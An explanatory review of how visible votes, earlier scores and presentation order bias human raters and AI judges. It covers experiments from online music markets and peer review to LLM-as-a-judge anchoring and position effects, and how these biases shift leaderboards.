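Those who got the explanations chosen through visible votes reported learning more. Their test scores were also higher, but not significantly, and professors rated the two sets of explanations about equally. Explanations appeared in order of popularity when votes were visible and in random order when votes were hidden. The benefit, if it was real, may therefore have come from putting promising explanations at the top, where busy voters would read them. With ten explanations to read, that could help more than voting independently, but a rater comparing only two answers has less need of it.

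### Seeing reasons instead of votes

Cascades depend on raters seeing what others chose but not why. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a version in which each person also sees their predecessors' private evidence. The evidence then keeps accumulating even when someone votes against her own impression, and a wrong majority eventually reverses. If each private impression is right 70% of the time, the eleventh rater would be right 92% of the time if she could see the first ten impressions, but 75% if she could see only the votes.

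Agranov and colleagues tested a similar difference in an experiment with 606 people. Participants had to guess whether an urn contained mostly red or mostly green balls, and saw a new ball before each guess. Seeing other people's guesses made them more accurate than working alone. Larger groups did better when participants could also see the balls that others had seen. But when they could see only others' guesses, groups of eight did no better than groups of four, even though everyone kept receiving new evidence and so no one was stuck in a permanent cascade.

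Seeing others' guesses helped even when everyone could see all the balls and the guesses should, in theory, have added nothing. People who saw them guessed correctly about 5% more often overall. The benefit was clearest when the numbers of red and green balls were close. People then chose the more common colour 79% of the time if they could see others' guesses and 73% if they could not. Agranov and colleagues think that people who had trouble adding up the evidence benefited from others who had already done it. Visible votes could help raters in the same way if they have to weigh a long list of strengths and weaknesses.

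Unlike a coloured ball, a rater's comment can be mistaken, and a confident explanation may persuade people who would have ignored a bare vote. But a comment such as "there is no 9:14 on Sundays" gives the next rater something to check. If three people write it, she can see that they all gave the same reason, which she could not have learned from three votes.

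## How far do visible votes move people in experiments?

Visible votes often change people's judgments, but the size of the change varies widely. Crowdworkers comparing model answers picked an answer 47% of the time when they read that most people preferred it, and 35% of the time when they read an irrelevant remark about it. On a news website, one early upvote raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. At a machine learning conference, however, the first reviewer to speak in a discussion had no measurable influence on the decision about the paper.

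### An invented majority

In one CoBBLEr test, Koo and colleagues gave crowdworkers a false statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better", before the workers compared two answers. The workers followed it at a rate of 0.47, against 0.25 for random choice, so the statistic seems to have nearly doubled the named answer's chances of being chosen.

Random choice is a poor comparison, though. As in the swap test, a chance rate of 0.25 makes sense only if raters saw each pair in both orders and the score counts pairs on which a rater picked the named answer both times. A perfectly consistent rater who ignored the statistic would then score 0.50, because the randomly named answer would be the one she prefers half the time.

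Real raters are less consistent. In the swap test, the workers reversed their choices on 20% to 40% of pairs. If they had ignored the claim, they would still have picked the named answer on about half of the other 60% to 80%, which gives a rate of 0.30 to 0.40 across all pairs.

Another CoBBLEr test fits this estimate. Koo and colleagues added a meaningless remark, such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples", and the workers chose the system it mentioned at a rate of 0.35. The claimed majority therefore seems to have added about 12 percentage points, not 22. However, GPT-4 got 0.0 on both tests, which doesn't fit this reading of the score, because a judge that ignored the sentences should often have agreed with them by chance. The exact size of the effect on people is therefore uncertain.

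### One early vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a larger experiment with 101,281 comments on a social news site. They randomly assigned each new comment to receive an upvote, a downvote or no added vote, so the three groups of comments should have been equally good on average.

The false upvote made users 32% more likely to vote for a comment, and its final score ended up 25% higher on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5 in every 100 readers would normally have upvoted a comment, about 6.6 would after the false upvote. A small change in behaviour can therefore noticeably change the total when many people read a comment and few vote.

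The downvote had no such lasting effect. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his own summary of the study, Taylor explains that some users corrected the false downvote while others added their own. The two reactions cancelled out in the long-run scores.

An upvote can raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion, by drawing attention to the comment. Users of the site upvoted more often than they downvoted, so extra voters tended to push scores up. Muchnik and colleagues concluded that higher turnout and changed opinions both contributed. Taylor reports little sign that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, but the share of upvotes changed within groups of users.

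Paid raters normally have to judge every item, so visible votes can't change who rates it. The 25% increase probably overstates the effect on their ratings. That figure is more relevant to datasets built from Reddit scores, such as Stanford Human Preferences. The size of the effect also depended on the topic and on whether users were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies.

### The same songs in eight worlds

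Early votes can also change which items become most popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many people had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

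Songs' shares of downloads varied more between these worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts, so the worlds differed by more than chance would explain. The most popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Songs that did best without counts rarely did badly with them, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish at almost any rank.

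Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement, so the differences came from the counts. In the second, participants who saw counts also saw the songs listed from most to least downloaded. The results were more unequal and less predictable in the second version, but popular songs had the best positions as well as the highest counts.

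People in one group can appear to agree strongly about which songs are good, while people in another group agree just as strongly about different songs. High agreement among raters who see each other's votes is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Comparing their ratings with those of a second, independent group would be a better check.

The download counts may have influenced which songs people tried more than how much they liked them. Participants chose what to listen to, and a song that nobody plays gets no downloads, however good it is. Raters who have to read both answers in a pair won't miss one this way unless they skim.

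Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. In a music market with 12,207 participants, they reversed the songs' displayed popularity, showing high counts for unpopular songs and low counts for popular ones. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not become real for the market as a whole.

### Estimates that come closer together

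Factual questions let researchers measure whether influence makes people more accurate as well as more alike. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, paid 144 students in Zurich for good estimates of figures such as Switzerland's population density. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing about the others.

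When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. They also became more confident. An identity explains how estimates can converge without improving the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 = (\bar{x}-\theta)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Here $x_i$ is person i's estimate, $\bar{x}$ is the average estimate, n is the number of people and θ is the true value. The left side is the average squared error of the individual estimates. The right side is the squared error of the average estimate plus a measure of how spread out the estimates are.

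Suppose an output deserves a score of 50 and three raters give it 40, 60 and 80. After seeing one another's scores, they change them to 55, 60 and 65. Their average squared error falls from 367 to 117, so the individual scores are more accurate on average. But the mean score is still 60, and the correct score now lies outside the range of their ratings. An analyst who treated the new scores as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 11.5, even though the mean is no more accurate.

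In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) pointed out that the students' individual estimates had improved. Rauhut and colleagues (2011) agreed in *Reply to Farrell*, but argued that this followed from the identity, because individual errors must shrink if estimates become less spread out while their average stays equally wrong. Both sides are right, but they address different questions. A better individual judgment helps someone choosing a model for herself, while a project that averages many ratings needs a better average.

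Social influence improves group estimates in some studies and harms them in others. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) argues that the result depends on how people's first estimates are distributed.

In the Zurich data, for example, the median first estimate of Switzerland's population density was 130 people per square kilometre, and the true figure was 184. A few enormous guesses pulled the average estimate up to 2,644. A student who guessed 130 and moved 2% of the way towards that average would have reached 180, close to the true figure. Moving halfway would have taken her to 1,387. Such extreme averages can't occur on a rating scale from 0 to 100, but a skewed set of scores could still pull raters in a helpful or harmful direction.

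### Experts who see other people's scores

Experts who have just reviewed a proposal have more reason to trust their first answer than students guessing a population density. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues (2019) recruited 277 faculty members from US medical schools to review 47 research proposals. After entering their scores, reviewers in the main group saw a range of overall scores supposedly given by others. The researchers had invented this range and placed it entirely above or below each reviewer's own score.

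Reviewers changed their overall scores in 47% of 393 reviews, almost always towards the invented scores. A control group saw only their own scores again and changed none of their 30 reviews. Most changes were one point on an eight-point scale. The average shift, including reviews that stayed the same, was about half a point.

Reviewers didn't know one another's identities, so they had little reason to conform for social approval. But they had reason to think that several colleagues disagreed with them, so a small adjustment was sensible. Teplitskiy and colleagues note that under a standard model of combining opinions, nearly everyone would have adjusted their scores. The experiment therefore shows that false scores can influence experts, but not that experts give real scores too much weight.

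Reviewers lowered 64% of very high scores but raised only 24% of very low ones. If raters of model outputs behave similarly, visible scores could hurt an unusual answer that some people love and others hate, because its admirers would change their scores more often than its critics would.

### Who speaks first in a discussion

Research on small groups had found that the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than members' initial opinions did. A later trial by Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, found no such effect from the person who opened a discussion. The trial took place at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, where three or four reviewers usually assessed each paper independently and then discussed it online.

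The trial involved 2,797 reviewers and 1,544 borderline papers on which they disagreed. The organisers could not force a particular reviewer to speak first, so they randomised whom they asked to do so, which is called an *encouragement design*. For 755 papers, they asked the reviewer with the highest initial score to open the discussion, and later asked the reviewer with the lowest score to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Without the second request, the experiment might also have changed who took part.

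Many reviewers complied. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, while the most negative reviewer opened 15% in the first and 59% in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers from the first group and 25% from the second, although it should have accepted more from the first if people followed the opener. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero (−8 to +1 percentage points).

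With this many papers, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points between the groups. But the requests changed the share of discussions with a positive or negative opener by only 44 points, so the groups would have differed by 6 points only if replacing a negative opener with a positive one raised the acceptance rate by about 14 points.

The result rules out smaller effects than this calculation suggests, because the difference was in the opposite direction to the one expected from herding. At the top of the interval, the groups differed by only 1 point, which would mean that replacing the opener changed the result by about 2 points. The estimate for review scores was even more precise. Scores rose by an average of 0.01 points in both groups, and the interval for the difference between these changes was −0.03 to +0.04 on a six-point scale. By the same calculation,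 replacing a negative opener with a positive one would have raised the average score by at most 0.1 points. These conversions assume that the requests affected decisions only by changing the opener.

Reviewers did respond to one another. The spread of scores for a paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, and the reviewers who opened discussions moved towards the average of the initial scores. Reviewers could all read one another's reviews during the discussion, so the opening comment may have contained little new information. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested whether seeing other scores has any influence. Stelmakh and colleagues tested only whether speaking first gives a reviewer extra influence, and reviewers can respond to their colleagues' scores without giving the first speaker extra weight.

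### Visible votes can help people find good answers

In Celis and colleagues' online-course experiment, described in the previous section, learners reported learning more with visible votes than with hidden ones. They reported learning less from explanations chosen by experts than from those chosen through visible votes. In the art course, learners who got the experts' choices also scored lower on the test.

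Outside professors nevertheless gave the experts' choices better grades. Perhaps the explanation that satisfies a professor doesn't always help a beginner most. Another possibility is that experts graded explanations one at a time, while voters saw them together and could choose two that complemented each other.

In the art course, votes were more concentrated on a few explanations when they were visible than when they were hidden, which is consistent with herding. In the programming course, few explanations were good, and visible and hidden voting selected similar ones. Visible votes may therefore have helped most when there were several good explanations that people had trouble finding.

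The comparison has a serious weakness because each course had three groups of voters who saw earlier votes but only one group who did not. About 100 learners then studied each group's chosen explanations. If the one hidden-vote group happened to choose badly, testing more learners would not show that another such group might have chosen better. The experiment would need several hidden-vote groups to separate the effect of seeing earlier votes from chance differences between groups.

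### Why the results differ

These experiments differed in several ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

| Study | What people could see | Did they record their own judgment first? | Could they choose not to vote or take part? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | A false claim about the majority | No | No | Rate of 0.47, against 0.35 after an irrelevant remark |
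| Muchnik and colleagues | One false early vote | No | Yes | Final scores up 25% after an upvote, little average change after a downvote |
| Salganik and colleagues | Download counts | No | Yes | Popularity more unequal and less predictable |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Others' estimates or their average | Yes | No | Estimates converged, with little change in group error |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | An invented range of scores | Yes | No | Changes in 47% of reviews, usually by one point |
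| Stelmakh and colleagues | Others' reviews and a discussion | Yes | Yes | No detectable effect of who opened the discussion |
| Celis and colleagues | Vote counts, with popular items at the top | No | Yes | More learning reported, test scores unclear |

People can still be influenced after recording their own opinion. The medical reviewers had already entered their scores when they saw other judgments, as had the Zurich students after the first round, and some still changed their answers. Recording an opinion first may limit how far people move, but none of these studies compared people who had done so with people who had not. It does show what people thought before they saw other judgments.

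Many experts also changed their scores after seeing the invented ones, although the most highly cited tenth of the medical reviewers did so about 24 percentage points less often than the others. The supposed source of the invented scores made little difference. Reviewers changed 48% of their reviews when told the scores came from their own discipline and 46% when told they came from another.

Knowing who disagrees might matter more. In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) showed some reviewers at another AI conference their colleagues' names during discussions and hid them from others. The conference accepted 37% of papers in the group with names and 36% in the group without. Status could still have influenced decisions, because a senior reviewer may persuade colleagues to reject one paper and accept another, which leaves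 the acceptance rate unchanged. Reviewers posted slightly more often when anonymous, and senior reviewers accounted for most of the difference.

The reasons reviewers gave in discussion may also explain part of the conference result. Reviewers who hear an argument, rather than see only a score, can reject it if it is weak or point out a mistake. This could make the first comment less important, but the reviewers had also read one another's reviews, so the trial cannot show whether the discussion or the reading mattered more.

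The effects were probably larger on the news and music sites because people could ignore items, so a visible count could draw their attention to an item before they judged it. This matters less for a rater who must compare two assigned answers, but visible votes may still influence her if the answers are close in quality or hard to check.

### Correcting votes people have already cast

When a dataset already contains votes that people cast after seeing earlier ones, an analyst can try to estimate how they would have voted without that influence. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, developed a method for answers on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It models the chance that the next vote is positive as

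$$P(\text{positive vote}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)\right)}$$

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's relative length and D is its rank on the page. The coefficients λ, ν and β measure the influence of earlier votes, length and position, respectively. The method fits these coefficients, predicts how people would vote if they saw the answer in different positions and with different earlier votes, and averages the predictions.

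Suppose λ = 1, q = −0.5, and length and position have no influence. If half of the earlier votes were positive, the next vote has a 50% chance of being positive. If 90% were positive, that chance rises to 60%, although the answer is no better. The method attributes the extra 10 percentage points to the earlier votes.

The method also uses the order of votes. Suppose one answer receives three upvotes and then three downvotes, while another receives alternating upvotes and downvotes, and both end with a net score of zero. The method gives the first a lower quality score (−0.146, compared with −0.118 for the second) because later voters downvoted it despite seeing a positive majority.

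On simulated votes, the method recovered the true ranking better than the ordinary score (upvotes minus downvotes), but this was an easy test because the simulation used the method's own voting model. Liu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality for real answers, so they used the tone of readers' comments and helpfulness ratings from the AI model GPT-4o instead. The method had a higher rank correlation with each of these measures than both the ordinary score and an earlier correction method in about three quarters of the 120 largest communities.

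The agreement was still weak. In the politics community, the correlation with comment tone rose from 0.03 to 0.17, and the correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The earlier method had already reached 0.15 and 0.21, so it accounts for most of the improvement. GPT-4o also read the comments before rating the answers, so the two tests are not fully independent.

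The correction depends on the strong assumption that answer length is the only feature that affects both the votes or position people see and their next vote. This would be false if, for example, a famous author attracted upvotes both early and late, even if no voter copied another. The data also omit people who read an answer and did not vote. Because λ has the same value throughout a community, the model cannot represent the asymmetry on the news site, where false upvotes accumulated but readers often corrected false downvotes.

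Agreement with the majority is also hard to interpret when readers can check whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues found high conformity in mathematics communities, which they attribute to the subject being exact and provable. If readers checked a proof and voted for it because it was correct, discounting their votes as herding would discard useful evidence.

A record of people's judgments before and after they saw others' would make it possible to measure how strongly each person resists influence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) proposes using that resistance to improve the group's estimate. This should help if people who know more are harder to move. Among the medical reviewers, however, the most highly cited people changed their scores least, but citation counts had almost no correlation with how close a reviewer's score was to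 the other reviewers' average. A project would need to check that resistant raters were more accurate before giving them more weight.

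## What if the earlier score comes from an AI, or the rater is one?

In rating projects, some AI models now supply a score or label for a person to check, and others do the judging themselves. Earlier judgments can influence the ratings in both cases. People who checked an AI's supposed readings of company reports missed 18% of simple misprints and 69% of the errors that broke the task's rules. When researchers added a low earlier score to the prompts of eight AI judges, seven scored the same answers lower, by up to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

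### People who check an AI's answers

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and workers judged whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, imitating errors that language models make on this task, so they controlled when the supposed AI was wrong.

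They randomised three features of the task. The first three statements were either all correct or all wrong. Some workers had to type in the right value when they rejected a statement. Half the workers could earn a bonus for being in the most accurate 10%. The results come from the last seven tables, where four statements were wrong and three were right.

The early errors made no meaningful difference. Workers who had seen three wrong statements in a row missed about as many later errors, and rejected about as many correct statements, as workers who had seen three right ones. The trial would probably have detected a change in accuracy of three percentage points or more, because with groups of the same size it detected a two-point difference between workers who had to supply the right value (68%) and those who did not (66%).

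The result also fits the face-finding experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, where it mattered little whether the model made most of its errors early or late. But in a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues cite, people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables may be too few to create a lasting impression, and a worker who overlooked the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less.

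Having to type in the correct value made workers miss more errors but also reject fewer correct statements, so their accuracy did not fall. The bonus had no consistent effect.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more statements, including correct ones. This is only a correlation, and the sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the AI was wrong. Four of the seven statements were wrong, so a general tendency to reject statements raised accuracy, but it would lower accuracy with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

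### When the AI is wrong

An AI's suggestion can inform a rater as well as mislead her. To distinguish these effects, researchers need to compare raters who see suggestions with raters who work alone, separately for right and wrong suggestions.

Suppose raters working alone label 70% of items correctly. When they see an AI's suggestion, they label 85% correctly if the suggestion is right and 40% if it is wrong. If the AI is right on 80% of items, the raters' overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%. If the AI is right on only 60%, their accuracy falls to 67%, which is below the 70% they reach alone.

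Even when suggestions raise accuracy, they can make the remaining errors more systematic, because the same wrong suggestion influences everyone who sees it. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot that found this pattern in language annotation. Agreement between raters is then weak evidence of quality, as it is with visible votes.

Some influence from wrong suggestions is reasonable, as it was for the medical reviewers who saw invented scores. That influence is clearly excessive if a rater would be more accurate overall by ignoring the AI.

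In Beck and colleagues' trial, workers caught 82% of misprints, such as confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. If these four kinds of error are given equal weight, workers missed about a third. The trial had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions helped or harmed.

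The 31% probably reflects workers misunderstanding the rules rather than blindly trusting the AI. In another table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct statement about BlackBerry's emissions, though blind trust would have led them to accept it. They probably misunderstood the rules there too, and might have made the same mistakes in both cases without the AI.

The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which participants deferred more. When they saw a system's assessment before forming their own, they usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The crowdworkers in *Bias in the Loop* were less compliant, perhaps because they could check most numbers against the table. An AI's score of 85 for a long essay is harder to check, so a rater may be more inclined to accept it.

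### Revising one's own score

A rater can avoid that influence by recording her own score before she sees the AI's, but her first score may then anchor her final one. To test for this kind of anchoring, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, had 108 researchers review the same invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites.

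Half of the reviewers first saw a broken animation, stuck on a frame in which the tool improved the main result by only 0.02 points. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to notice a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. The working animation showed an improvement of 0.40 points, and the reviewers could then revise their scores. A control group saw the working version from the start. Because the fault was in the website, reviewers had no reason to punish the paper's authors for it.

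If reviewers anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below the control group's. The averages were close:

| Score | Before the correction | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

Neither revised score differed significantly from the control group's, but the trial could easily have missed anchoring in the overall scores. Liu and colleagues planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but reviewers' scores varied more than they expected. With that much variation, two groups of 54 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. The broken animation had lowered overall scores by only 0.52 points. Even if no reviewer had changed an overall score afterward, the trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting that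 gap.

The scores for evidence support a stronger conclusion. Liu and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen control score was higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, counting ties as half. If the groups didn't differ, this would be 50%. It was 64% before the correction and 49% afterwards (95% confidence interval 38% to 59%). The full gap is therefore unlikely to have remained after the correction, but half of it could have.

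Anchoring may also be stronger among uncertain reviewers. The 13 who reported low confidence gave revised overall scores averaging 5.62, compared with 6.15 for the 13 low-confidence reviewers in the control group. These groups are too small to support a conclusion.

Reviewers in the trial also had an unusually good reason to change their minds, and no colleagues were watching. A rater who learns only that an AI disagrees with her has less reason to change her score, so a small revision would not prove that she had anchored on her first one.

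### An earlier score in an AI judge's prompt

Anything in an AI judge's prompt can affect its output, even though the judge doesn't get tired or worry about looking inconsistent. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. The first prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring rules. The second also described the answer as a revision. The third added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They ran each combination of model, answer and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how much a model's output varies), for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

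Seven models gave lower average scores with the third prompt than with the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points (95% interval 0.25 to 1.14), and GPT-4.1 dropped by 0.41. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, and its average barely changed. If a developer accepted only answers with a score of at least 4, Claude's acceptance rate would fall by 22 percentage points, although the answers were the same. The average drop was smallest for code review (0.05 points) and largest for factual questions (0.34).

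The random scores contained no information about the answers, but the prompt presented them as real, and all were below 4, the mark for acceptance. A judge that treated them as real had some reason to look for faults.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the third prompt also added the attempt number. Two closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave mixed evidence. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. Changing that earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. Under the anchoring formula given earlier, a rater who moves 80% of the way from the anchor to their own judgment would score the same text 0.58 points higher after a 3.9 than after a 1.0. GPT-4.1 may instead have reacted to the presence of a low earlier score, regardless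 of its exact value.

In the other test, which used a summary, the size of the earlier score did matter, and each extra point raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues removed this effect by adding a warning to disregard earlier scores, but the total drop in GPT-4.1's score was still 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

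Earlier labels had a similar influence on GPT-4.1 when it checked business messages for compliance with rules. On 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 was right 22% of the time with a plain prompt and 11% of the time when the prompt included the wrong label. On 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, adding random wrong labels lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. In this task, the warning did prevent the average loss of accuracy.

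These tests used only wrong labels, so they measure how much an earlier label can reduce an AI judge's accuracy but not how much a correct one can improve it.

### Earlier verdicts and readers' endorsements

Developers sometimes save money by sending an AI judge many items in one conversation, which makes carry-over possible. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes/no questions, such as whether code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. Each model judged the items in fresh conversations and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers.

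The history changed a model's majority verdict over ten runs in 15.3% of comparisons (29% for code and 6% for meals). Random variation probably explains only a small part of this, because in 88% of the comparisons that Temkit could classify, the model had given the same verdict in every usable fresh run. Five earlier verdicts had about as much influence as fifty.

The direction of the effect is unclear. Temkit's abstract describes a shift towards the earlier verdicts, but the paper's formula and examples show models moving away from a history of mostly "no" answers. For instance, GPT-4.1 Nano judged an angry complaint about a product inappropriate in all ten fresh runs. After ten mostly negative verdicts, it judged the same complaint appropriate every time. The study is good evidence that earlier verdicts can change later ones, but it can't show whether assimilation or contrast is more common.

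AI judges also respond to claims about what other people prefer. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, studied three models that return a choice and its probability without writing any explanation. The researchers presented two texts, with a note that 80% of previous readers preferred one and 20% the other, and then swapped the notes. The instructions said to judge only the texts. Even so, the swap often changed the choice:

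| Model | Humour | Helpfulness | Summaries | Same request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 22% | 18% | 16% | 2% to 3% |
| Clef Flash | 10% | 10% | 12% | About 3% |
| Perplexity Decider | 40% | 27% | 34% | 0% to 0.1% |

Perplexity Decider almost never changed its choice when the request stayed the same, yet endorsements swayed it the most. Repeating a request is therefore a poor test of whether a judge is independent, because a judge can follow irrelevant information very consistently.

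These endorsements were unrelated to the texts' quality. On humour, giving one text the favourable note lowered Perplexity Decider's agreement with human raters by about 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on which text received it. In most other cases, overall agreement changed little, presumably because the false endorsements corrected some bad choices and reversed some good ones.

Claims about an earlier AI judge generally influenced choices less than claims about readers did, but this was not always true of scores. When Perplexity Decider rated the relevance of summaries, switching from an unfavourable to a favourable claim raised its score by 10 points out of 100 if the claim was about an AI judge, and by 7 if it was about readers.

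### Do AI judges prefer one side?

Many AI judges have a position effect, sometimes a large one. In the pairs that Wedgwood and colleagues shuffled, GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. By the swap-test formula given earlier, Claude's 61.2% implies that it would choose whichever response came second on at least 22% of pairs.

Other judges showed different position effects. Agrawal and Mamidi found that Jev favoured the second text in all three tasks, while Clef Flash showed almost no position effect. Perplexity Decider favoured the first text for humour and the second for helpfulness.

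The letters attached to the texts had a separate effect. When Agrawal and Mamidi swapped the labels A and B independently of position, Clef Flash favoured A by about 9 percentage points for humour and B by about 8 for summaries. An experiment that always calls the first text A can't separate the effect of the label from that of position. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores for single answers also changed when researchers reordered the scoring rules, renamed the score levels or altered the reference answer.

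Larger or newer models are sometimes more affected. In the test with earlier scores, Llama 3.3 70B shifted slightly more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In people, order effects depend partly on whether they update their beliefs as evidence arrives or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that many models differed from people in this respect, and that order effects were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. Developers therefore need to test their own judge model on the kind of task they give it.

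### How swapping sides can hide a fixed choice

Counterbalancing stops an AI judge's position effect from favouring either competitor, but it can also make a judge that ignores the answers look undecided. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare such a judge to a student who always marks the first option without reading the question. If the examiner swaps the options on half the exam papers, the student seems to choose each answer half the time.

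Suppose three judges each compare answers X and Y 20 times in each order:

| Judge | Votes for X on the left | Votes for X on the right | X's share of all votes | Right-hand slot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers X | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the right | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% | 100% |
| Has no preference | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% |

If X appears on each side equally often, it gets half the votes both from a judge that always picks the right-hand answer and from a judge with no preference. The two judges differ only in how often they pick the right-hand answer. Even that rate can look normal across a whole dataset if a judge always picks the left on some pairs and the right on others, so researchers need to check each pair separately.

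Won and colleagues did this for nine models and 18 dilemmas about values, with 20 answers in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so on average it appeared perfectly balanced between the two options. It had the same most common letter before and after the swap in 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did in all 18. A model with no preference would do this by chance in about 34% of dilemmas, so Claude Sonnet 5's result of 9 out of 18 is inconclusive.

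When Won and colleagues accessed the models differently and let them reason before answering, the figure fell to 4 of 18 for both Opus and DeepSeek. The models' earlier balance had therefore come largely from how the researchers had queried them. For Opus, part of the fall came from switching interfaces, before the researchers turned on reasoning.

These dilemmas had no better or worse answer, and the researchers posed them in Korean, so the exact rates may not apply to judges of model outputs, but the same averaging problem does. Suppose model X would win 80% of comparisons on the content of its answers, but position alone decides the judge's choice on 40% of pairs. Averaged over both orders, X wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. X's lead looks much smaller than it should, even though the judge favoured neither model. A developer could reveal this by reporting, alongside the win rate, how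 often the judge picked the same slot in both orders.

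## When do these effects change a leaderboard or a trained model?

An order effect changes a leaderboard when it consistently favours the same model. If the favoured position adds 0.2 to an answer's log odds of winning, a model that always has that position gains about 35 Elo points, while a model that has it half the time gains almost nothing. Similarly, a bias unrelated to the answers only adds noise to a reward model's training data, but a bias that consistently favours one kind of answer gives the reward model a preference that raters do not have.

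### What a position effect is worth

The 35 points come from multiplying 0.2 by 173.7, the number of Elo points in one unit of log odds. Between equally good models, the favoured slot would win 55% of the votes. A faulty shuffle does less harm than a fixed order. If a model has the favoured slot in a fraction f of its comparisons, and position adds η to the log odds, its rating rises by about

$$173.7\,\eta\,(2f-1)$$

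points, provided the contests are fairly close. With η = 0.2 and the favoured slot 60% of the time, the model gains 7 points.

In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, the second response's lead over the first is ln(41.6/36.5) = 0.131 in log odds, or about 23 Elo points. Counting each undecided task as half a win for each response reduces the lead to 18 points. Both figures are upper limits on the order effect, since the second responses may have been better.

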